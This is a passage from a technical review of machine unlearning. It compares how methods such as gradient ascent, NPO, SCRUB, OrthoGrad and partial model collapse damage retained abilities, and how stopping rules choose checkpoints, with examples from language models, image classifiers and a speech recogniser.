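These results are more credible as a general pattern, in which the model approaches the reference and then moves away from it, than as exact values. The paper describes AGU's distance as lowest around step 60, which is hard to reconcile with an average first-hitting time of 92. It also gives AGU's accuracy on retained classes as about 92 per cent in this experiment but about 65 per cent in another that appears to use the same model and forget set.

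### Collateral damage by distance

Collateral damage can affect material closely related to what was removed, unrelated abilities, or the model's general fluency. A single test of general ability may completely miss damage to the related material.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure how damage changes with distance. They took the topics of the biology questions in WMDP and, for each of the 584 topics, retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles. A language model then wrote questions from the articles, about 353,000 in all. If U(θ, c) is the accuracy of a model with weights θ on questions about topic c, the ripple effect at distance x is

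R(x) = average of U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′) over all topics c′ at distance x

where θ′ is the unlearned model. For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other flu viruses. Those around rank 100 cover other viruses and virology, and those beyond 500 are essentially unrelated.

Eight unlearning methods applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct all did the most damage near the target and less further away, but the size and reach of the damage varied. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. Models trained with GradDiff or with TAR, which is designed to resist later fine-tuning, lost accuracy at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same models with MMLU had found little loss of general ability.

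The forgetting was also narrower than the WMDP scores suggested. Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying knowledge. For a developer who wants to remove dangerous biology, this means the methods removed too little, but the same result would look like low collateral damage if the neighbouring topics were harmless. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly reports that the loss rose more on claims in the forget set than on related claims outside it.

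They argue that these profiles depend on the method and hardly at all on the model. Their evidence covers two methods. They compared ELM across four model families, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set, across two.

Dolgova and Stich explain why damage concentrates nearby. They analyse linear regression, in which a model with weights θ predicts a number as x · θ, and apply gradient ascent to one deleted example x_f. If e_f is the model's error on that example before the run, the error after T steps is

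(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T · e_f

where η is the learning rate. Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, so it grows exponentially. The error on a retained example x_q changes by

(x_q · x_f / ‖x_f‖²) · [(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1] · e_f

The bracket is the same for every retained example, so only the overlap x_q · x_f determines which ones are damaged most. The expected excess in squared error, compared with retraining, is proportional to the square of this overlap. For vectors of equal length, the overlap is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, so an example with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted one has nine times the expected excess error of an example with a cosine of 0.3.

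The couch experiment shows the effect in a real network. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Dolgova and Stich propose local teacher distillation, in which a small model trained only on the nearest retained pictures supplies the labels for the forget set.

| Pictures | Retrained reference | Gradient ascent | Local teacher distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retained pictures | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
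| Retained couches | 99.7 | 66.6 | 97.4 |
| Couches in the test set | 49.6 | 31.0 | 43.0 |
| Removed couches | 47.4 | 68.6 | 53.4 |

Gradient ascent lowered the score on the whole retain set by 1.3 points and on the retained couches by 33.1 points. Those couches make up about half a per cent of the retain set, so even a loss of this size lowers the overall average by less than 0.2 points. A broad measure also hid local damage in Mushtaq and colleagues' refusal experiments, where MMLU accuracy hardly changed while refusals on a neighbouring topic collapsed.

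Adding retained examples to the training doesn't fully solve the problem. Dolgova and Stich analyse a method that gives the forget set random labels and also trains on the retain set. In their simplified model, this method can match the reference on every retained training example and still differ from it on new examples that resemble the forget set. A developer should therefore test for damage on examples like these that were not used in training.

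The developer can look for those neighbours before the run. Dolgova and Stich group the retained examples by similarity to the forget set, apply a single step of gradient ascent to a copy of the model, and measure how much accuracy each group loses. The groups that lose the most are the ones to monitor.

Damage can also reach text unrelated to the subject. Scholten and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages and picked out the tokens that also occur in TOFU's forget set. A model unlearned with NPO gave these tokens probabilities that were on average 0.12 lower than those from a model that had never seen the forget set. Some tokens went from almost certain to almost impossible. Many of these tokens are ordinary words that hold a sentence together, so this damage may show up as poor writing before it shows up on a knowledge test.

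A model that has lost all fluency can look as if it has successfully forgotten. *FAME* reports that gradient ascent seemed to forget well in a model with a billion weights mainly because it had destroyed the model's behaviour in general. Some methods produce nonsense only in response to forget-set questions, so the developer has to check fluency on ordinary prompts to detect general damage.

### Damage before, with or after the removal

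The order of removal and damage determines whether the run contains a good model. If the target metric reaches its intended level before retained ability falls below the lowest acceptable level, every checkpoint between those two steps is acceptable on both measures, unless the target metric overshoots in between. If retained ability falls below that level first, no checkpoint is acceptable unless the lost ability returns. If both happen between the same two evaluations, the saved checkpoints don't show which happened first.

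The couch experiment is evidence that damage can come first. When gradient ascent ended, the model still recognised 68.6 per cent of the removed couches, 21 points more than the reference, so it had not forgotten enough. Yet it had already stopped recognising a third of the retained couches. Its accuracy on the two groups was almost the same, so it had mostly become worse at recognising couches in general. More steps would have brought accuracy on the removed couches closer to the reference, but they would also have further reduced accuracy on the retained ones.

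AGU also lost retained ability early. Its accuracy on retained classes fell from 92.6 per cent to 91.6 by step 60, the reported step with the lowest average divergence from the reference, and to 91.5 by step 80. Almost nine tenths of the loss therefore happened before the model began to move away from the reference. The loss was small and gradual, but checking for damage only after overshoot would have missed most of it. With SRAGU, accuracy rose slightly throughout the run, so early damage is not inevitable.

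The linear model suggests that damage and forgetting often begin together but that tests detect them at different times. At every step, the prediction for a retained example moves by a fixed fraction of the deleted example's movement. Suppose all vectors have length 1, the error on the deleted example grows by 10 per cent per step, and a test registers a change only when it reaches ten times e_f. The deleted example reaches this level at step 26, a retained example whose cosine with it is 0.5 at step 32, and one whose cosine is 0.1 at step 49. A developer who tests only distant retained examples would therefore think there were 23 steps in which to stop after the deletion registers, when damage to the nearer example registers after six.

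This calculation covers one deleted example and a model far simpler than a neural network, but it fits the *ShadowBench* run with NPO, in which answers on the forget set and the retain set got worse together. Wang and colleagues' measurements on TOFU give slightly more support to stopping early, since the harm to other texts lagged behind the forgetting for about the first 20 steps.

Cases where damage clearly follows removal are easiest to find when the target metric is narrow. A model can stop answering a fixed set of questions correctly while it still knows most of the subject, and its knowledge of neighbouring subjects is then largely intact too. If the developer requires deeper removal, the order may reverse. In *ShadowBench*, the hidden knowledge lasted until the model's general abilities broke down. Whether damage comes after removal in a given run can therefore depend on the metric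 used to measure removal.

Gradient ascent keeps adding damage after the behaviour is removed, but with other methods later checkpoints aren't always worse. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight checkpoints for each of their methods. With RMU, accuracy fell steadily. With ELM it dropped sharply at the start, with GradDiff it fell through the early checkpoints, and with both it then partly recovered. Stopping late would therefore do the most damage with RMU.

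Eight checkpoints are too few to show whether the neighbouring topics collapsed before or after the target topics. On this benchmark, a recovery in accuracy is good for the harmless neighbouring topics, but if accuracy also rises on the target topics, some of the unwanted knowledge has come back. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the stopping point is a setting of the method like any other, and that the usual comparison of one forget score with one retain score does not test it.

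### A collapse that the model recovers from

The clearest recovery comes from partial model collapse, the method that Scholten and colleagues propose. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output is known to lose variety gradually until it gives the same kind of answer every time. They cause this problem deliberately, but only for the questions in the forget set.

For each forget question q, the current model writes several answers. The method scores each answer x by

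r(x) = 1 − overlap of x with the original model's answer

and trains on x̂, the answer with the highest score, while also training on the retain set. The objective is to maximise

λ · average of log p(x | q) on the retain set + average of log p(x̂ | q) on the forget questions

In the next epoch the model writes new answers, which tend to be further from the original, and the process repeats. Scholten and colleagues prove that the expected value of e^r converges to its maximum if the original model gives some probability to an answer with the highest possible score and training introduces no estimation or fitting errors.

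The change can be abrupt. In one run with a Llama model of 3 billion weights, the reward reached its maximum within the first 50 steps, or two epochs. With Phi-1.5 and ten answers per question, the answers to the forget questions collapsed only in the eighth epoch. Retained ability was measured on TOFU's remaining authors, real authors and world facts. In all three models tested, the largest with 12 billion weights, it fell most in the epoch in which the answers to the forget questions collapsed, and then recovered quickly. With the other methods, retained ability began to fall at the start of the run.

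A rule that ends the run at the first sign of damage would leave this model at its worst point, because the good models appear only after the dip. Going back to the previous checkpoint would restore the lost ability, but also the answers the developer wanted to remove.

The recovery was not always complete. Accuracy on MMLU was 1.1 points lower for Phi-1.5, 1.2 for Llama and 2.2 for Gemma-3-12b, the largest model, than before the models had learned about TOFU's authors. Phi-1.5 lost more on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where it fell from 76.2 to 68.9 per cent. Some of these losses may come from the fine-tuning that taught the models about those authors. Scholten and colleagues leave relearning tests to future work, so their results show that the answers disappeared from the output, even under repeated sampling, but not that the knowledge is gone.

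This method differs in several ways from runs whose damage lasts. The model trains towards answers that it already produces with some probability, so the updates from the forget questions shrink as it learns those answers, as in ordinary training. The reward also has a maximum, and once the model reaches it, the method doesn't push the model further. The retain set then provides most of the training signal and can repair the damage with little to counteract it. In GradDiff the retain set also pulls the model back, but the forget term counteracts it and has no lower limit.

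This explanation fits the results, although no experiment has tested its parts separately. With a larger λ, the model kept more of its ability and removal was sometimes weaker, which supports a role for the retain set. Scholten and colleagues suggest that the model ends up in a different region of weights that perform well, separated from the original region by weights that perform badly. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after the dip would test this, since the averaged models should perform badly if the suggestion is right.

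A developer who sees a dip in retained ability can save the checkpoint and continue the run to see whether the ability returns. Recovery is plausible if the forget set's updates have become small, but updates that remain large will probably do more damage. Earlier runs are a poor guide to how long to wait. When Scholten and colleagues switched on gradient checkpointing, which saves memory and should not affect the results, the same settings and random seed produced entirely different trajectories.

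## Stopping rules applied from outside the training objective

A developer can leave the training method unchanged and use measurements to decide when to end the run. Stopping rules differ in what the developer must know beforehand, how much testing they require, and which model they select when the target metric collapses between two evaluations.

The earlier example, a sudden fall from 90 per cent to 10 with a target of 30, is used for all the stopping rules in this section. The fall happens between steps 412 and 422. With evaluations and saves every 50 steps, the reading is 90 at step 400 and 10 at step 450. As before, m̂(t) and û(t) are the measured target metric and retained ability at step t, m* is the intended level of the metric, u* is the lowest acceptable level of retained ability, and s is the step of the model that the developer keeps. T is the last step of training.

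### A fixed number of steps

The simplest rule is to choose T before the run and keep the last model, so that s = T. This requires no testing during the run, only some earlier experience with the method. In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2026) ran gradient ascent for 5 epochs and training on random labels for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

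The margin for error can be small. In another of their experiments on the same photographs, 15 epochs of training on random labels removed too little and 20 removed too much. In the running example, a budget of 400 steps produces a model that has lost none of the behaviour, while a budget of 450 produces one 20 points past the target. The developer can find out which has happened only by testing the final model.

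A budget taken from earlier runs also assumes that the collapse comes at about the same step each time, which *Between Suppression and Collapse* gives reason to doubt. Its test protocol, LENS, checks whether a model still endorses a political narrative when the prompt asks for it directly, attributes it to somebody else, or sets it beside a rival explanation. The two narratives tested were that NATO's expansion is to blame for Russia's war against Ukraine, and that the United States exploits Taiwan and then abandons it. The experimenters applied four unlearning methods to four models of about 12 billion weights, in two to four languages each, for a total of 104 runs at the same learning rate. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 260, then chose the best one from each run.

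For each method and narrative, the median chosen step was between 150 and 180. Individual choices ranged from step 10 to step 260, the first and last steps available. The table gives the chosen steps for the Taiwan narrative in two of the models.

| Model and method | English | Ukrainian | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-12B, gradient ascent | 170 | 240 | 180 | 160 |
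| Gemma-12B, NPO | 210 | 160 | 190 | 190 |
| Qwen-14B, gradient ascent | 40 | 70 | 80 | 200 |
| Qwen-14B, NPO | 50 | 110 | 90 | 80 |

A budget of 170 steps would roughly suit Gemma but is more than three times the step chosen for the English Qwen runs. Some of this spread is noise, because each choice rests on 15 responses per checkpoint. The choice is also nearly arbitrary when neighbouring checkpoints are about equally good. But the gap between the two models in English is too large and consistent to ignore.

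### A threshold on the target metric

A developer who tests during the run can stop as soon as the metric reaches its target:

s = the first evaluated t with m̂(t) ≤ m*

The threshold rule requires a value for m* and one test on the forget set every k steps. In the example, it fires at step 450 and returns a model at 10 per cent. A fixed budget of 450 steps would have given the same model, but the threshold rule doesn't require the developer to predict when the collapse will come. When the fall is much shorter than the evaluation interval, the next evaluation comes on average about k/2 steps after it, or 25 steps here, and gradient ascent continues to damage the model during those steps.

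The rule can also fire too early, because it needs only one low reading. Suppose the true value stays two standard errors above m*. Each reading then has about a 2 per cent chance of falling below m*, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent readings does so is 37 per cent. Using the same test questions every time lowers this figure, because the errors are then correlated. Requiring two low readings in a row makes accidental stops rarer still, but delays every correct stop by k steps.

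### Matching a reference level

The threshold can come from text that the model has never seen. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed an early version of this for gradient ascent. They worked with GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion weights and 200-token passages that attackers can extract fairly easily. They used two measures:

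- Memorization accuracy, MA(x), is the share of positions in passage x at which the model's most probable next token is the right one.
- Extraction likelihood, EL_n(x), gives the model the beginning of the passage and lets it continue. It is the share of n-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the rest of the passage, averaged over beginnings of every length.

With n = 10, a passage counts as forgotten when

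EL₁₀(x) ≤ average EL₁₀ on unseen passages, and MA(x) ≤ average MA on unseen passages

Memorization accuracy takes a single pass through the model, while extraction likelihood takes 190 continuations for a 200-token passage, or up to about 20,000 generated tokens. Extraction likelihood will probably also fall more suddenly. If the model predicted each token correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, memorization accuracy would still be 90 per cent, but only 35 per cent of ten-token sequences would match.

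Jang and colleagues reported that gradient ascent could make the larger models forget target passages with little or no loss of general ability. Later results on TOFU and MUSE were much worse, but those runs involved removing more material. Jang and colleagues also found that removing many passages at once caused substantial damage, and that removing them in successive small groups reduced the damage. Using small groups also lets the developer set a separate stopping point for each group.

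Their criterion is biased towards removing too much. Unless all unseen passages score the same, some score above the average, so a model could fail the test on a passage it had never seen. Requiring every passage to pass is therefore a stricter standard than retraining without those passages would meet. The criterion also has no lower limit, so a model that produces only gibberish passes.

Shi and Wang take the reference level from the original model instead. They aim for the original model's accuracy on a small validation set when the forget set is a random selection of pictures, and for zero when it is a whole class. In the running example, however, any reference level between 10 and 90 per cent gives the same stopping point, step 450.

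### Capping the loss of retained ability

A two-sided rule adds a condition on retained ability:

s = the first evaluated t with m̂(t) ≤ m* and û(t) ≥ u*

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule of this kind for SCRUB, an unlearning method for image classifiers. SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains the working model to differ from that copy on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. Training stops when the error on the forget set has risen without harming performance on the retain set.

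SCRUB alternates between an epoch on the forget set and an epoch on the retain set, then finishes with extra retain epochs to repair any damage. A test straight after a forget epoch could show a loss of ability that the next epoch would repair, so the developer should apply the cap after a retain epoch.

Suppose that in the running example retained ability falls below u* at step 440. The one-sided threshold returns the damaged model at step 450. The two-sided rule returns nothing, which is more useful because the developer then knows that no saved model is acceptable and can search between the checkpoints or change the method. This rule requires a second test at every evaluation, and it protects only the abilities that the second test measures.

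*Between Suppression and Collapse* combines both sides in one score. If r is the share of the unwanted answers that the run has removed and g is the share of outputs that are empty, repetitive or otherwise broken, the score is

r · (1 − g)²

A model that has lost the whole narrative but breaks down in 30 per cent of its answers scores 0.49, the same as a model that has lost 49 per cent of the narrative and never breaks down. A developer who would refuse to release the first model needs to set a cap on g as well as use the score.

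Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, enforce a cap during training. Their starting point is that a model already does well on the retain set before the run, so training only has to keep it there. Improving it further risks overfitting to the retain set and gets in the way of forgetting. They write the problem as

minimise ℓ_f(θ) subject to ℓ_r(θ) ≤ ε, with ε = (1 + α) · ℓ_r(original model)

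where α is the relative increase in retain loss that the developer will accept. In place of a fixed coefficient, they use a multiplier λ that changes during the run. Each step moves the weights to reduce ℓ_f + λ(ℓ_r − ε) and then updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(ℓ_r − ε))

When the retain loss is above the cap, λ grows and training shifts towards repair. When the loss is below the cap, λ shrinks, possibly to zero, and training concentrates on forgetting.

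The multiplier λ takes time to rise. Suppose the cap is 0.55, η_λ is 0.01, and a collapse raises the retain loss to 2.55. Each step then adds 0.02 to λ, so λ rises by at most 0.2 during a collapse that lasts 10 steps. A larger η_λ makes λ respond faster but also makes it more sensitive to noise, because each update uses the loss on a single batch. The method also keeps λ fixed during an initial warm-up, so a collapse in that period does not raise it.

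How much a given α allows the model to degrade depends on the retain set. A model that gives memorised answers a probability of 0.99 per token has a loss of about 0.01, so α = 0.1 allows that probability to fall only to 0.989. On ordinary text with a loss of 2, the same α allows the loss to rise to 2.2, which lowers the typical probability of a token by 18 per cent.

The theory behind the multiplier assumes that both losses are convex functions of the model's outputs and that some model falls strictly below the cap. The original model meets the second condition whenever α is positive. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the main result may not strictly hold for a network with finitely many weights, though they expect modern models to be flexible enough for it to hold approximately. A developer should therefore check that the final model satisfies the cap.

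The paper reports results on TOFU and MUSE that match or exceed those of earlier methods. It also introduces a new forgetting loss, so the results don't show how much the multiplier contributed. The algorithm runs for a fixed number of epochs, so the multiplier doesn't determine when it stops.

### Going back to a saved checkpoint

A developer who saves checkpoints can train past the target on purpose and choose afterwards:

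s = the saved t with û(t) ≥ u* and the smallest |m̂(t) − m*|

A developer who saves adapters during training can easily undo a late stop by discarding the later ones. At the 4 to 9 seconds per step that Lee and colleagues measured, 100 unnecessary steps would take about 7 to 15 minutes on their machine. Stopping too early is still a risk, because there is no later checkpoint to choose. When the adapters are small enough to save often, it usually makes sense to err on the side of stopping late.

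Kurmanji and colleagues turn this into a procedure called rewinding, for cases where a very high error on the removed examples would give them away. The developer first collects validation examples of the same kind as the forget set. If the forget set has only pictures of one class, so does the validation set. SCRUB then runs as usual, with a checkpoint after every epoch. At the end, the developer measures the final model's error on the validation examples, e_v(T), and compares it with the error on the forget set at each epoch, e_f(t):

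s = the saved t with the smallest |e_f(t) − e_v(T)|

The reasoning is that the final model has forgotten as much as it ever will, so whatever it still gets right on the validation examples must come from general knowledge gained from the retain set. The forget set should therefore be about as hard for it as the validation examples.

Kurmanji and colleagues tested this with an attacker who tries to tell removed pictures from ones the model never saw. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In one experiment, a model had to forget 100 CIFAR-10 pictures from a single class while keeping the rest of that class.

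| Model | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% |
| SCRUB, last checkpoint | 78.0% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 58.7% |
| Retrained reference | 54.0% |

Without rewinding, the removal run made the pictures easier to identify than before. Rewinding removed most of that exposure, but it changed the chosen checkpoint in only one of the four settings in that comparison. Kurmanji and colleagues expect rewinding to matter most when the forget set is a small part of a class, because the model still recognises other members of the class well and the right error on the removed pictures is low.

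The procedure works only if the final model is still good at everything else. If gradient ascent leaves a language model producing gibberish, the final error on the validation examples is close to its maximum, and the rule picks a ruined checkpoint. In that case, the developer could instead take the reference from the original model, as Shi and Wang do.

Rewinding also works less well when the metric fluctuates. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) measured attack accuracy after every epoch of SCRUB. On one dataset, accuracy swung sharply between epochs. In another run, it dropped to 50 per cent as soon as unlearning began and later rose slightly. A first-crossing rule would have stopped that run almost immediately. Choosing the checkpoint closest to the reference would compare all the epochs, but a single epoch may match only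 because of a momentary swing, so it is worth checking the neighbouring epochs too.

### When saved checkpoints do not help

Choosing the best of many checkpoints on a small test favours those that scored well by chance. Suppose 26 checkpoints all still show the behaviour in half their answers, and the developer tests each on 15 responses with independent errors. On average, the lowest measured rate would be about 26 percentage points below the true rate. Real checkpoints from one run are tested on the same prompts and resemble their neighbours, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

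LENS retests each chosen checkpoint on 150 responses, including the 15 used to choose it, and some did badly. For Gemma-12B in Simplified Chinese, one checkpoint chosen for the Ukraine narrative gave broken output in 72 per cent of cases. For Qwen-14B in Traditional Chinese, the original model endorsed the Taiwan narrative in 64 of 150 answers, while the checkpoints chosen for the four methods endorsed it in 88 to 103.

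Selection noise may explain part of this. Another possible reason is that a rule that ranks checkpoints always returns one, even if none is good. For one English run on the Ukraine narrative, the rule selected step 10, where endorsements had fallen only from 78 to 72. A developer can deal with both problems by setting minimum standards, testing the selected checkpoint on fresh examples, and accepting that the run may have produced nothing usable.

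Choosing better among saved models does not help if the good model lies between two saves. In the running example, the developer can repeat the 50 steps and save an adapter after each one. If the metric only falls over those steps, the developer can find the crossing by testing the middle adapter, keeping the half that contains the crossing, and repeating. This takes about six evaluations instead of 50. If the metric is noisy, it is worth testing the adapters on either side of the result too.

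Shi and Wang look for better models away from the training path. Let θ_o be the original model and θ_p the model at the end of an ordinary removal run. They connect the two with a curve,

φ(x) = (1 − x)²θ_o + 2x(1 − x)θ_c + x²θ_p, with x from 0 to 1

and train only the control point θ_c, which determines how the curve bends. At each training step they pick a random x and adjust θ_c so that the model at that point does well on the retain set and badly on the forget set. In the adaptive version, the forgetting part switches off whenever accuracy on the forget set reaches its reference. Afterwards, they choose the best x.

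They compared this with checkpoint selection on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training images to be forgotten. They measured how far each model's accuracy was from the retrained reference model's, in percentage points, averaged over the forget, retain and test sets. A 20-epoch run on random labels forgot too much. Its best saved checkpoint had a gap of 1.04 points, and the best model on the curve had a gap of 0.43. A 15-epoch run forgot too little. None of its earlier checkpoints was better than the last, but the best model on the curve had a gap of 0.62.

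Shi and Wang attribute their improvement over checkpoint selection to searching a continuous path instead of separate snapshots, but their control experiment points to another explanation. A straight line from θ_o to θ_p is just as continuous, yet the best model on it was always the end point, so the improvement must come largely from the extra training of θ_c, which checkpoint selection did not receive. They also compared the curve with one checkpoint per epoch and did not test more frequent saves. The straight line they tested ran all the way from the original model, so averaging two neighbouring checkpoints might still work.

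Computing the curve takes longer than selection. With a standard run on random labels, it raised the total time from 6.2 to 12.2 minutes, compared with 106 minutes for retraining. All of these results are for image classifiers.

Shi and Wang also argue that every rule that returns a single model faces a problem, because different examples may be best forgotten at different steps. If 100 examples each had a best epoch drawn independently from ten, a developer would need about 3 × 10⁹⁹ separate runs for a 95 per cent chance that all 100 best epochs coincide in one of them. They concede that real examples are correlated, so the number itself means little. A curve doesn't remove the difficulty, because the developer still has to release one model from it.

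Checkpoints from the original training offer another way to avoid choosing a step. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint θ₀ that developers saved before the model saw the unwanted data. That checkpoint can't replace the finished model, because it lacks everything the model learned later. They fine-tune it on the forget set to get θ₁ and then subtract the difference from the finished model:

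θ_new = θ_finished − a(θ₁ − θ₀)

The developer now chooses the strength *a* and can try a new value without further training. The target metric could still jump as *a* increases, but the developer can test values as close together as necessary on either side of the jump.

### A rule with a guarantee

None of these rules guarantees anything about qualities that the developer didn't measure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a guarantee in a different setting, where an agent learns to choose actions that earn a reward. The developer often can't specify the true reward R₀ and trains on an approximation R₁. Training then tends to improve the true reward at first and may later reduce it. A removal run can go wrong in the same way, with the forgetting score as the approximation.

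They describe an agent's behaviour by a vector v that records how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The expected total reward is the dot product v · R. Let ψ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between R₀ and R₁, ignoring any part of a reward that cannot affect which behaviour is better. The rule keeps model i at the first point where

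(v_{i+1} − v_i) · R₁ / ‖v_{i+1} − v_i‖ < sin(ψ) · ‖R₁‖

The left side is the gain in approximate reward per unit of change in behaviour. It equals ‖R₁‖ times the cosine of the angle between that change and R₁, so the rule stops training when this angle exceeds 90° − ψ. Beyond that angle, the change would lower at least one reward within an angle ψ of R₁, and that reward might be the true one. If ψ is 30°, training stops when the gain per unit of change drops below half its maximum.

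If ψ is an upper limit, the true reward never falls before the stop. If the gain per unit of change also shrinks steadily during training, the rule stops at the model with the best worst case on the training path. Without that second condition, the rule may stop at a poor point, but the true reward still won't fall before then. If ψ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

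Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. The rule stops training when any one of the possible true rewards would fall, even though most of them would go on rising. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases without the rule and in none with it, but agents trained under the rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

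A removal run on a language model doesn't meet the assumptions:

- The objective has to be linear in behaviour. A reward for refusals can be, but the log-probability of a forget set isn't. Nor is a preference for 30 per cent over both 90 and 10, because a linear function can't peak in the middle of a line.
- The developer has to know v, or estimate it from samples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens.
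- The developer needs a trustworthy limit on ψ. Expensive tests of the true objective could supply an estimate, but hardly a limit.

The requirement that gains shrink steadily is a less serious obstacle. The rule measures progress per unit of change in behaviour rather than per step, so a long flat stretch followed by a collapse can still meet this requirement. The inequality also compares any two models, regardless of what lies between them, so it could approve or reject a jump as a whole if the other assumptions held. For removal runs, it suggests only a rough comparison of how much forgetting each further change in the model's answers brings.

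### The rules compared

| Rule | What it needs | Testing | Result if the metric jumps between two evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Similar earlier runs | None during the run | Untouched or overshot model, depending on the budget |
| Threshold on the target metric | A target level | One test per interval | First model after the jump |
| Reference matching | Comparable unseen examples | The same, plus tests on the unseen examples | First model after the jump |
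| Two-sided rule | Limits for forgetting and ability | Two tests per interval | First model after the jump if its ability is intact, otherwise none |
| Multiplier, as in Entesari and colleagues | A cap on retain loss and a separate rule for the end | Retain loss on every batch | Repair begins late, and the cap may fail for a time |
| Choice among checkpoints, including rewinding | Storage, a reference and fresh test examples | Tests on all saved models | Model before or after the jump, unless the developer repeats the interval |
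| Trained curve, as in Shi and Wang | A finished run and further training | A few tests along the curve | Possibly a model that no checkpoint contains |
| Rule of Karwowski and colleagues | A linear objective, the behaviour vector and a limit on the angle | Estimates of behaviour at every comparison | Accepts or rejects the whole jump, but the guarantee doesn't extend to language-model removal runs |

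## When the choice of threshold matters

In the running example, every threshold between 10 and 90 per cent stops the run at step 450 and produces the same model, because no evaluation takes place during the collapse. The choice of threshold hardly matters in such a run, but the developer also has no control over where the run ends.

### Making a speech recogniser forget a voice

In 2025 Shamsian and colleagues tried to make Whisper-Tiny, a small open speech recogniser, unable to transcribe one person's voice. They used LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of recorded English. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists their work among a small number of attempts at unlearning in speech recognition.

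They used nine tenths of one training speaker's recordings as the forget set and held back the other tenth to test whether the forgetting extended to new recordings of the same voice. The retain set was a random tenth of the remaining training data, and they measured collateral damage on LibriSpeech's test set. They repeated the experiment with five speakers.

The target metric was the word error rate, which is the number of words the model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Unlike the metrics in earlier examples, it rises as the model forgets. Whisper sometimes adds words that nobody said, which can push the rate above 100 per cent, so Shamsian and colleagues capped it there. Each run stopped once the rate on the forget set reached 75 per cent, or after 30 epochs.

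OrthoGrad is designed to keep forgetting from interfering with retained examples. At each step, it calculates the average gradient on a batch from the forget set and removes every component along the gradient of any example in a retain batch. A small enough step in the remaining direction leaves the loss on those retained examples unchanged. The full method then adds a share of the ordinary retain gradient and trains only a LoRA adapter. A simpler variant removes only the component along the average retain gradient.

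The error on the forget set stayed low through the early epochs and then jumped late in the run. It often rose from 60 to 80 per cent within a single epoch. Shamsian and colleagues conclude that the exact threshold makes little difference, because nearby thresholds give checkpoints from much the same stage of training.

### The same threshold, very different models

The exact threshold probably matters little when the effect comes suddenly. If the error passes both 60 and 80 per cent between the same two evaluations, every threshold in that range returns the same model. But that model's error may be well above all of them. When Shamsian and colleagues compared variants of OrthoGrad, runs that should have stopped at 75 per cent error on the forget set ended with average errors between 92 and 100 per cent. Because errors were capped at 100 per cent, these averages also don't show how far past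 100 some models had gone.

Ending at 95 per cent instead of 75 may do no harm here, because the aim was to make the model fail on this voice. More importantly, the variant that protects only the average retain gradient passed 75 per cent on the forget set but reached just 64 per cent on new recordings of the same speaker, so it met the stopping rule but missed the target on the voice itself. This variant also worked well for some speakers and badly for others.

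Word error rate on the test set after stopping ranged from 14 to 100 per cent across the methods compared. At the upper end, the model could no longer transcribe anybody. SCRUB either failed to forget the speaker or made the model collapse, even after a search over learning rates and numbers of unlearning epochs. All methods used the same threshold, so it can't explain these differences.

Shamsian and colleagues' supporting plot covers only OrthoGrad, though its caption says they observed the jump across methods. The caption doesn't give the number of speakers or runs, and the plot can't show how much the timing or steepness of the jump varied. They didn't rerun the experiment with other thresholds.

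They used a similar rule on image classifiers, where the overshoot is easier to see. On CIFAR-10, the forget set was 5,000 randomly chosen pictures, and a run stopped once accuracy on them was no more than half a percentage point above the original model's test accuracy of 82.0 per cent. The table gives the results of four methods, with standard deviations over three seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run).

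| Method | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.1 ± 0.3 | 82.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.4 ± 22.6 | 34.9 ± 22.9 |
| SCRUB | 40.2 ± 5.4 | 38.6 ± 4.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 81.4 ± 0.6 | 69.3 ± 1.1 |
| OrthoGrad | 81.2 ± 2.9 | 73.4 ± 0.4 |

The last two methods ended within a point of the target on average, while gradient ascent and SCRUB overshot it by more than 40 points. A likely explanation is that accuracy fell much further between evaluations with gradient ascent and SCRUB. The large spread for gradient ascent fits this, since small differences in timing cause large differences in the final model when accuracy falls steeply.

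Whether 75 per cent is the right target for a speech recogniser is a separate issue. Ok and colleagues argue that a recogniser should treat a forgotten speaker like any other unfamiliar speaker. In their experiment, which used a different model and collection of recordings, the original model had a word error rate of 8.9 per cent on five speakers, and a retrained reference had 11.1 per cent. Even a run that stopped at exactly 75 per cent would overshoot that reference by about 64 percentage points.

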